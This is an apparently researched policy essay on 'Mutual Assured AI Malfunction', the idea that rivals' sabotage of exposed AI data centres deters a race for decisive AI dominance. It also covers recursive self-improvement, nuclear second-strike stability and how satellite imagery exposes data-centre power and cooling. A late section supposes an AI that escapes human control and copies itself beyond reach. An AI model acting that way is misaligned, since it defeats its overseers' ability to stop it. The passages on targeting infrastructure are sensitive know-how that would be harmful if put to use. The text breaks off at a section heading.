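# Does the vulnerability of AI data centres deter a bid for decisive dominance?

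## What is the claim that vulnerable data centres deter a bid for AI dominance?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the theory that great powers will refrain from trying to dominate one another through artificial intelligence because each expects its rivals to wreck any such project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they revised that April, also covers national competitiveness and how to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, but strategists have argued over its deterrence claim.

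### Chips, training runs and weights

The theory depends on advanced AI's need for a lot of equipment in a few places. During a training run, specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. It produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

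Compute is the usual word for the computing power that all this takes. Companies get it from data centres, which are large buildings or whole campuses that house the chips, their power supply and cooling. A model needs compute for training and again every time it runs, so a developer that wanted to run a hundred thousand copies at once would need enough chips for all of them. An attack on a data centre can therefore interrupt a training run or shut down copies that are already working. The model's weights survive if another copy is stored elsewhere.

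### Punishment and denial

To deter someone is to talk them out of an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make them suffer for it afterwards. Deterrence by denial makes them expect the act to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, explains denial with a parked car: cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat all send the thief off to an easier target. (The camera arguably does some punishing too.)

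Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, works by punishment. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons, safe enough from attack, to devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to human-level AI, boils this down to one line. Suppose a state is thinking about a first strike. With probability π it destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and the state suffers destruction D. The attempt costs I either way, and waiting counts as zero, because a state that waits survives. The strike then pays only if

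V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I set at zero and D at 100, purely for illustration, any prize above about 11 justifies the strike if it has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to exceed 900. Missile submarines that nobody can find push π towards zero, and then no prize is big enough.

In this inequality, denial changes π and punishment changes D. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by what the defender's weapons hit. Denial disrupts the aggressor's forces, which makes the defender more likely to repel the attack, while punishment damages civilian assets, which increases the aggressor's losses from attacking.

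### The argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its argument has four steps. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, restated them in September 2025 after a round of criticism.

The first step is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Hendrycks said that AI would provoke sabotage if it helped find nuclear submarines or mobile launchers, or designed a missile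 shield good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Each of these capabilities raises π. Superpowers have reason to cooperate against AI that helps people make biological weapons, he said, because that danger comes from rogue actors.

On this account, a state could get that far ahead by automating AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the fully autonomous form an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors, and the successors are better at it. On the podcast, Hendrycks imagined a company with some 200 researchers suddenly having 100,000 world-class ones, each working at a hundred times human speed. He added that the three most-cited AI researchers all think people might lose control of such a process. If the leading state keeps control of its superintelligence, it can use it against others, and if it loses control, everyone is in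 danger, including its allies. A rival government is therefore threatened in either case and does not have to work out which one it faces.

The next claim is that such a project would be easy to find and disable. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that Hendrycks and Khoja say are too large and hot to put underground easily. Satellites would spot a giant data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. Hendrycks also claimed that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging program, would let a spy agency read nearly everything happening at the leading American laboratories. This is an interested party's assertion, though he named a specific means of access. The supply of the best chips is also fragile, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe powerful states could block it for months or years.

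The next step in the argument is that rivals, having both motive and means, will disable the project. Promises of good behaviour would not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Some critics doubt that governments have the foresight to act this way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, and need no grand theory of AI to do so. Those mandates are good evidence that states would prepare an attack, but they don't settle whether a head of government would order one against a country with nuclear weapons.

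The last step in the argument is that the expected attack deters the bid, because a state that foresees sabotage has nothing to gain from trying. Hendrycks expects states to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones, and to leave superintelligence for a later arrangement that includes more parties and makes clear how the benefits are shared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state in a race wants to slow its opponent down, but under mutual deterrence each state also slows its own development.

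### The escalation ladder

"Disable" covers a wide range of acts, which *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges as a ladder. The bottom rung is espionage, in which a state learns what its rival is building and where. Next is covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly and nobody is sure why. Above that are overt cyberattacks that shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. Then come physical strikes on the data centres themselves. At the top are wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI.

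Hendrycks relies almost entirely on the lower and middle rungs. He told Frazier and colleagues that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because an attacker can disable the surrounding power plant instead. He also wants data centres kept away from cities, because a power plant that also serves a city is a poor target for an attacker hoping to avoid a war. He compares this separation to the Cold War practice of aiming missiles at military bases instead of population centres.

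The escalation ladder is supposed to let a state send warnings as well as do damage. If a state has never said exactly what it will not tolerate, its first small act of sabotage would warn a rival that it is near the limit, and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happens. This works only while small acts of sabotage remain possible. According to *Against racing to AGI*, if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, and a state that wanted to uphold it would have to consider firing on a nuclear power's territory.

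*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a more violent escalation ladder. It starts with cyberattacks, followed by hired criminals who cut cables or blow up buildings, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missiles, tactical nuclear weapons, and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would burn out electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before, but that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. If so, the conflict over AI could help create the conditions in which the more extreme attacks seem usable.

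### Where the comparison with MAD bends

Hendrycks told Frazier that he used the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that there are many differences between them. Two of these differences change how the deterrence works.

MAD deters by threatening punishment, whereas MAIM deters mainly by threatening to make the project fail. Without retaliation, D in the inequality is zero, and a bid for dominance is worthwhile whenever V is greater than I/π. If the project costs 1 and dominance is worth 1,000, sabotage has to bring the chance of success below one in a thousand before the bid stops being worthwhile. This calculation is crude, because it leaves out the risk that the top rungs bring real punishment and treats the loss of a few data centres as part of the project's cost. Still, it shows that sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is more decisive, which is awkward for the theory.

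Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and his co-authors raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it is unclear why it would give in. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. The state has to spend money on protection that it would have spent on research, it may choose a less dangerous route than full automation, and others can infer its aims from its refusal to stop. Even if all of this is true, it would only slow a rival, which is less than deterring one. For deterrence, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on their belief that no state would in practice press on whatever the consequences once it expected such a strong response.

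The other difference is timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, but a "maiming attack" has to come before a rival gains dominance, because afterwards it may be too late. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this by assuming that the first state to control human-level AI dominates the others completely, leaving nobody able to strike back. That assumption is not evidence about the world, but anyone who accepts the first step of the MAIM argument has more or less accepted it already. Hendrycks and Khoja openly accept that MAIM needs no retaliation, and write that it does not even require the victim to know who attacked. They compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

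Strategists usually distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it believes its rival is about to strike, from a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival's future rise in power. Hendrycks and Khoja speak of pre-emption, but a state that attacked a rival's training run would be acting on a forecast of what the model will be able to do and what its owners will do with it, not on evidence like an army massing at a border. If the forecast is wrong, the state will have bombed or hacked a civilian industry for nothing, but by the time it has proof, the rival may already have won. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the point at which disruption is clearly warranted, and think that most projections leave months to years between its start and superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the critics they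 answer, thinks it could be days to weeks.

MAIM is also meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off the dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims that readers have often confused. The descriptive claim is that MAIM already exists: data centres are exposed and rivals have the means to attack them, so a bid for dominance invites sabotage. The normative claim is that states should preserve this standoff and make it safer.

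Hendrycks has qualified the descriptive claim. Later in March 2025 he told Frazier that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he was not saying China currently talked in these terms. He expected the logic to take hold once decision-makers believed that very powerful AI might arrive within the decade, which makes the claim a forecast. Data centres may already be physically exposed, but this deters a government only if it believes that someone would exploit the exposure.

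Delaney puts the probability of the forecast at roughly 25%, which he gets by multiplying his estimates for three premises. For simplicity, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the would-be saboteur. The first premise is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). The second is that, if China expects this, it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%). The third is that, if both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

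Delaney offers these as his own judgements. His second premise is that China actually attacks, so the 25% is mostly an estimate of the chance that sabotage happens and works. It hardly accounts for deterrence in the strict sense, where the threat alone is enough and nobody attacks a data centre. Delaney does note that an American government that foresaw all this might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

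The normative claim needs further premises. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to clarify the escalation ladder, talk regularly about what they will not accept, and develop ways to inspect one another's data centres, and they advise against hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. Delaney compares three outcomes: a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, a standoff that ends in a negotiated joint slowdown, and a world in which China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Which of these a person should risk depends on how bad they think nuclear war would be, how likely it is that researchers can make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how they feel about a future shared with China. Someone could accept the description and still want to escape the standoff, and Delaney lists what such a person would recommend, including hardened data centres and a public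 promise of severe retaliation. This vulnerability is therefore partly a matter of choice, and a government that believes the description has a motive to reduce it.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike

The idea of bombing a data centre to stop a dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the earliest writers to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, called in TIME magazine for a worldwide halt. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, asked governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, including military ones, cap the compute anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track all the chips sold. It said that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, used the phrase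 in its headline.

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied it and said he meant that states should be ready to destroy such a data centre even if it belonged to a nuclear-armed state. *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces his reply.

Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) compares MAIM with Yudkowsky's proposed treaty. Under the treaty, states that attacked a data centre would be enforcing a rule that also bound them, since they would already have shut down their own clusters. Minimal MAIM needs no treaty, and a state can threaten its rival's data centres while it continues to fill its own. Delaney suspects that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, it would provoke the United States to escalate. The more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, so Hendrycks and his co-authors start from mutual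 threats but end up fairly close to Yudkowsky's treaty. As MIRI spells out, both proposals assume that there is a level of AI progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt, and that interrupting it there would prevent superintelligence.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on five conditions. First, the prize must be decisive, because no government will risk a war over a lead that brings only ordinary advantages. Second, the target must be vulnerable to means that a rival actually has. Third, the damage must last, because an attacker who stops the leader for only a few weeks has taken a huge risk for very little. Delaney's six months is a reasonable minimum. Fourth, the threat must be believable, above all when the target belongs to a nuclear power that has promised to retaliate. Fifth, rivals must be able to see the project early enough to act. *Against racing to AGI* predicts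 that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI, which would weaken the second and fifth conditions.

Some of these conditions are also in tension with each other. Delaney observes that if automated research takes off very fast, China may miss its chance to respond, and if it goes slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM has the best chance of working between these extremes, when reaching superintelligence takes months to years.

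## Could a lead in AI let one actor dominate all others?

MAIM depends on the possibility that a lead in AI could give one actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that an actor has this when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*).

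Dominance over all other actors is a very high bar. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and may require a position that no present or future attack could overturn. The United States and Russia, for example, can each destroy the other today, but neither can control the other. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* proposes a military test for decisive advantage, which a state meets if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

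A state could fail this test and still be dominant in most ordinary senses. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Winter-Levy said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war when it cares enough about an issue, which limits what Washington can make it do. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and can hardly coerce it. So even if a lead in AI made a country enormously rich and unbeatable in conventional war, its nuclear rivals could still refuse to give up territory or change their regimes. They would therefore have much less reason to start a war over a data centre, though they would still have a lot to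 resent.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument for a decisive lead starts from automated AI research. Researchers improve algorithms, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model does more of the research. But ideas tend to get harder to find once people have found the easy ones, which works against this feedback loop.

Suppose two developers advance at the same pace, with the follower six months behind. The leader then automates its research, and its pace rises tenfold. Six months later, the follower reaches the same point and speeds up by the same factor. The table measures everything in years of progress at the original pace, counting from the moment the leader accelerates.

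| Months since the leader accelerated | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A lead worth six months of progress has become a lead worth five years. In calendar time it is still six months, because at month 12 the follower is where the leader was at month 6. Accelerating lets the leader do more in those six months but doesn't give it more time. For the advantage to be decisive, the leader has to use it within those six months or use it to hold the follower back.

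The same thing can happen to whole economies. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but Forethought argues that growth might keep accelerating once AI can do all human work. If one economy follows the same path as another six months later, the leader is less than 2% bigger when output doubles every 20 years, but 64 times as big when output doubles every month. Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone, but only if it tried hard to pull away.

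All of this depends on three assumptions. One is that the leader accelerates first. If the follower automates its research first and then progresses at ten times the old pace, it closes a six-month deficit in about 20 days and overtakes the leader. This could happen even if the leader has better models today, because a developer with slightly worse models and many more chips might be able to run more automated researchers.

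Another assumption is that the gains do not level off. If progress stops after the equivalent of two years, the leader reaches that limit in about ten weeks and the follower reaches it six months later, closing the gap. For about half a year, the leader would have technology roughly two years ahead of its rival's. That is a large advantage but hardly enough to dominate the world, unless those two years of progress include something extraordinary.

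The last assumption is that nothing leaks. If the follower steals the leader's weights in the third month, it closes a gap of almost three years of progress overnight, though it still needs the chips to run them. Slower leaks help the follower less. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay argues that spying, gossip and imitation happen at an ordinary human pace. If an idea takes a year to reach the follower, and the leader is moving ten times as fast as before, the leader has made ten years of progress at the old pace by the time the idea arrives.

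### Is the loop running yet?

A tenfold acceleration is an assumption, and whether anything like it is under way is partly an empirical question. The most careful attempt to answer it so far is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 September. The paper examines when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Most of its authors are academic economists, and the lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

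Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. For the last quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% more research effort per point.

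The best available estimate is that each extra point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%, compounded. When the American developer Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8, so by this measure the loop does not yet sustain itself.

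Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the recent return would be at the threshold. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising.

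The laboratories' other measurements are consistent with a rising return but don't establish its size. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions about AI research. Its Claude Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, though line counts are weak evidence of productivity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. That shows a large increase in use but is a poor measure of what the AI coders accomplish.

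Even complete automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off, but in the model of Cunningham and colleagues the process can die out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research runs short of something AI cannot supply. Artificial researchers still need chips to run experiments, and both chips and training data might become scarce.

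In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that developers share can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when no single developer's progress is. All developers would then advance rapidly, and a leader that isolated itself to protect its advantage might lose access to the shared improvements driving that progress. The model also allows a developer's progress to become self-amplifying before it visibly speeds up, so a rival watching for acceleration might notice the change late.

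### How far apart are the contenders?

The follower in the example was six months behind, which is close to the real gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capabilities index, compared the two countries' models up to about December 2025. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

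The gap looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (April 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The two findings are compatible, since a few months of progress may add only a few per cent to a test score. But "near parity" is a misleading summary if research is about to accelerate, because the outcome would then depend on who reaches that point first and by how many months.

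A lead is also hard to measure in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that new models come out at intervals and seldom score exactly the same, so an analyst has to compare the lagging model with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all, and each method gives a different lag. Estimates for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how much the method matters. Epoch AI found that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight index points since January 2026. But another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months.

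Whether open models trail the leaders by four months or seven, they make it harder to keep a lead through secrecy, because anyone can download something close to what the leaders had earlier in the year. This is the strongest evidence that followers can catch up quickly, but it comes from a period when progress was fast but not explosive, and when developers chose to publish their model weights. A company that thought its next model would be decisive would presumably keep the weights to itself.

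The gap in resources may matter more than the gap in models. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, well ahead of China, Caixin Global reported. Investment is only a rough proxy for compute, but much of it goes on chips and data centres. China has the advantage in researchers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, and China's share is growing. If AI systems take over the research, the number of researchers a country has will depend on how many chips it can run them on, and China's advantage will count for less when the race matters most.

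### From better software to power over others

Five years of progress in AI would not bring five years of progress in every other field. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is most likely to accelerate in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, and that messier fields will move much more slowly. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Companies have to install new technology and persuade people to use it. Building a semiconductor factory takes two and a half to six and a half years, and building a data centre takes 15 months to five and a half years.

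Those construction times come from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report that models when an early lead lasts. Sytsma gives one of two economies a head start of three to 24 months in technology, AI use and hardware, then simulates the next 20 years under thousands of combinations of assumptions. The follower catches up in about 20% of them. The leader ends up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how easily capital moves.

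These percentages are easy to misread as probabilities. The model's most important parameter describes whether a technological lead reinforces itself, and Sytsma draws it uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. Positive values produce some form of intelligence explosion, so the choice of range alone puts one in more than three-fifths of the simulated worlds. Unsurprisingly, 96% of the hundredfold gaps occur in those worlds. Sytsma acknowledges that the upper end of the range has no historical precedent.

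In the other 4%, the leader pulls away without an intelligence explosion. This nearly always happens because it spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI, and it learns from that use how to improve the technology. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for its efficient models. Such efficiency can close the gap in models without narrowing the gap in data centres.

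Sytsma also tests whether the follower can stop the leader by restricting its chips and infrastructure once the leader is five times richer. When an intelligence explosion is under way, even the strongest restrictions prevent a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases, compared with 93% when there is no explosion. A government that took this seriously would want to act before it could be sure that an explosion had begun, and MAIM depends on that pressure to act early.

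But the explosive cases take about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold gap, which gives rivals a long time to react. And a hundredfold gap is only a tenth of the gap between North Korea and its adversaries. Even at this rate, economic growth alone would leave the winner facing states that could still destroy its cities. The lead becomes decisive in Bostrom's sense only if the winner can use its wealth or software to disarm those states.

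### Submarines, launchers and bunkers

An attacker can take away a state's ability to retaliate in three ways. It can destroy the state's weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the weapons in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani examined each and doubted that AI would let an attacker do any of them reliably.

Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so the attacker has to rely mostly on sound, but the oceans are getting noisier and submarines are getting quieter. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender can respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Missing even one submarine would be catastrophic for the attacker, because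 it may carry as many as 200 warheads.

Specialists mostly expect missile submarines to remain safe in the near term. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real, though gradual, improvement in detection. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are safe today. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that the technologies that threaten submarines can also protect them, and Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argued instead that sensors everywhere and large-scale data analysis could expose even moving targets. Sanchez's survey is the better guide to the next few years because it is more recent and examines particular technologies,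 though it is less useful for judging what a superintelligence might invent.

Missiles on trucks are more exposed. Governments already collect more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and AI is well suited to searching them for a particular kind of vehicle. But Lalwani described some very cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers, that a defender far behind in AI could still use.

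Both guests were least certain about command systems. An AI-assisted cyberattack might blind a rival's early warning or delay its orders. But nuclear states use separate networks with different software, some parts are not digital, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions for the commander if Britain is destroyed. Russia had a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically. An attacker also cannot rehearse, because a test on the real network would look like the start of a war.

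The United States has been discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's small arsenal, though not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the fair point that defences only have to stop the weapons that survive a first strike, not the whole arsenal.

Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of the victim's 300 warheads, leaving 15. If the attacker's defences stop each of these 94% of the time, about one would get through on average, and there is a 60% chance that at least one does. This calculation treats the warheads as independent, which makes the attacker's prospects look better than they are, because a single undetected submarine would leave far more than 15.

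Whether the risk of one surviving warhead is enough to deter an attack is a political judgement. According to Winter-Levy, most academic strategists think an attacker gains nothing useful by destroying 90% of an arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. An AI lead that didn't enable a perfect first strike might therefore make an American threat more believable, and frighten China or Russia, well before it amounted to domination.

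The strongest argument that a lead in AI could let one actor dominate is about production. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly and cheaply build what it needs for a disarming strike, and states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. This argument is serious because much of the reassurance in the expert literature rests on how expensive it would be to fill an ocean with sensors to find submarines. However, the buildup it describes would take years and be visible to satellites.

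Winter-Levy identified what may be the more dangerous case, in which an AI system suddenly becomes much better at interpreting data that a government has already collected. Nothing visible would change, so the victim wouldn't know that it needed to move its launchers. A government could gain this advantage within a six-month lead because it wouldn't have to build a factory first. It could also launch a cyberattack on the follower's AI programme in that time, which would lengthen the lead.

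The leader would then have to trust its AI. Lalwani asked whether a president, told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons, would believe it and stake the country on an attack that nobody could test beforehand. She and Winter-Levy think political caution would remain even if the technical obstacles were overcome. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to subdue the Soviet Union, and cited Vietnam and the Taliban as cases where overwhelming technology did not bring political control. Those two cases are less reassuring than they sound, because America failed to govern hostile populations on the other side of the world, and a state that had disarmed its rivals might not need to govern anybody.

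On present evidence, a decisive advantage over nuclear powers would require a very fast, secret acceleration in AI that produced a way of disarming them that specialists cannot now foresee. This is possible, but nobody has a good method for estimating how likely it is. For MAIM, however, what matters is what the other government believes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left the countries that industrialised far ahead of everyone else, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. Chinese officials could find this alarming even if they don't share Bostrom's theory.

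### Who would the winner be?

MAIM assumes the contenders are states, and its argument is at least coherent when they are. A government has territory and a population, so others can threaten to punish it as well as to sabotage its project. It also largely controls whether the project goes ahead.

This argument fits a company less well than a state. Cunningham and colleagues ask readers to imagine that either the American government or Anthropic has AI vastly superior to everyone else's. Anthropic has no cities to threaten. If China threatened its data centres, it would in effect be threatening the American government, which might not know how advanced the company's AI was, or might be unwilling to shut down a firm that its economy and armed forces relied on. But a company's own government can send in inspectors or cut off its electricity without starting a war. A company could become very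 powerful before it escaped that control, but to dominate other countries it would have to take over its own state or get that state's protection.

A faction inside a state might find domination easier. The LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay suggests that a small group that had seized power in a coup might make an all-out effort to outgrow the world. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. The submarines that deter foreign attacks do not protect citizens from their own officials. Foreign threats are also a weak restraint, because the plotters may not care much about damage to the country, and the legitimate government, which does care, may not know about the plot. Once the faction holds power, it controls the state's nuclear weapons, so foreign governments face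 the same problem as before with a more reckless opponent.

An AI that had escaped human control would be even harder to deter. It would have no population to protect, and there is no reason to assume that it would value its host country's cities, so the threat of nuclear retaliation might not deter it. Destroying the chips it ran on could still stop it, provided it had not already copied itself elsewhere. Its developers can be deterred from building it, but only if they believe they might lose control of it, and that belief would give them a good reason to stop even if nobody were threatening their data centre.

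## How exposed are AI data centres to physical attack?

Nearly all of an AI project's chips are in data centres, which are much harder to hide or move than a submarine or a missile on a truck. Iran, Ukraine and Russia each attacked data centres during wars in 2026, and these attacks provide some evidence of what happens when a drone hits one.

### Large, fixed and visible from orbit

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin, a national security fellow, attributes this vulnerability to the size of data centres, their fixed locations and the way their systems depend on each other. An average data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, and those used for frontier AI can be far larger. Stargate UAE, a campus that Iran has explicitly threatened, was originally planned to cover ten square miles. Unlike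 bombers, data centres cannot be moved when their location looks unsafe.

Size also gives a data centre some protection. A drone that sets fire to one hall of a large campus may leave the others standing, so disabling the whole campus would take either many hits or one hit on something all the halls share.

Power and cooling equipment are the obvious targets. AI chips give off so much heat that operators put cooling equipment outside, on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale* explains how Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans to estimate how much electricity a site uses. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed, but an attacker mostly needs to know where the equipment is. Epoch AI's public satellite viewer labels substations, on-site power,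 backup power and cooling separately, which could help an attacker choose targets.

Satellite pictures can also show which buildings are working. In an August 2026 image of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, some of the cooling fans have coloured smears over them because they were moving when the satellite passed. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the building beneath was operating. Epoch AI works from commercial images, permits, company announcements and news reports. An intelligence agency has all of these, plus its own satellites and spies.

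Most data centres are well secured against intruders, but their guards, fences, cameras and alarms offer no protection from missiles, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation, describes some cheap improvements. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance, and combine radar, cameras and radio sensors to spot approaching drones. Stopping the drones is harder, because aviation law usually forbids companies to jam or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones don't use a radio link that could be jammed.

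### How much computing power is in a few places?

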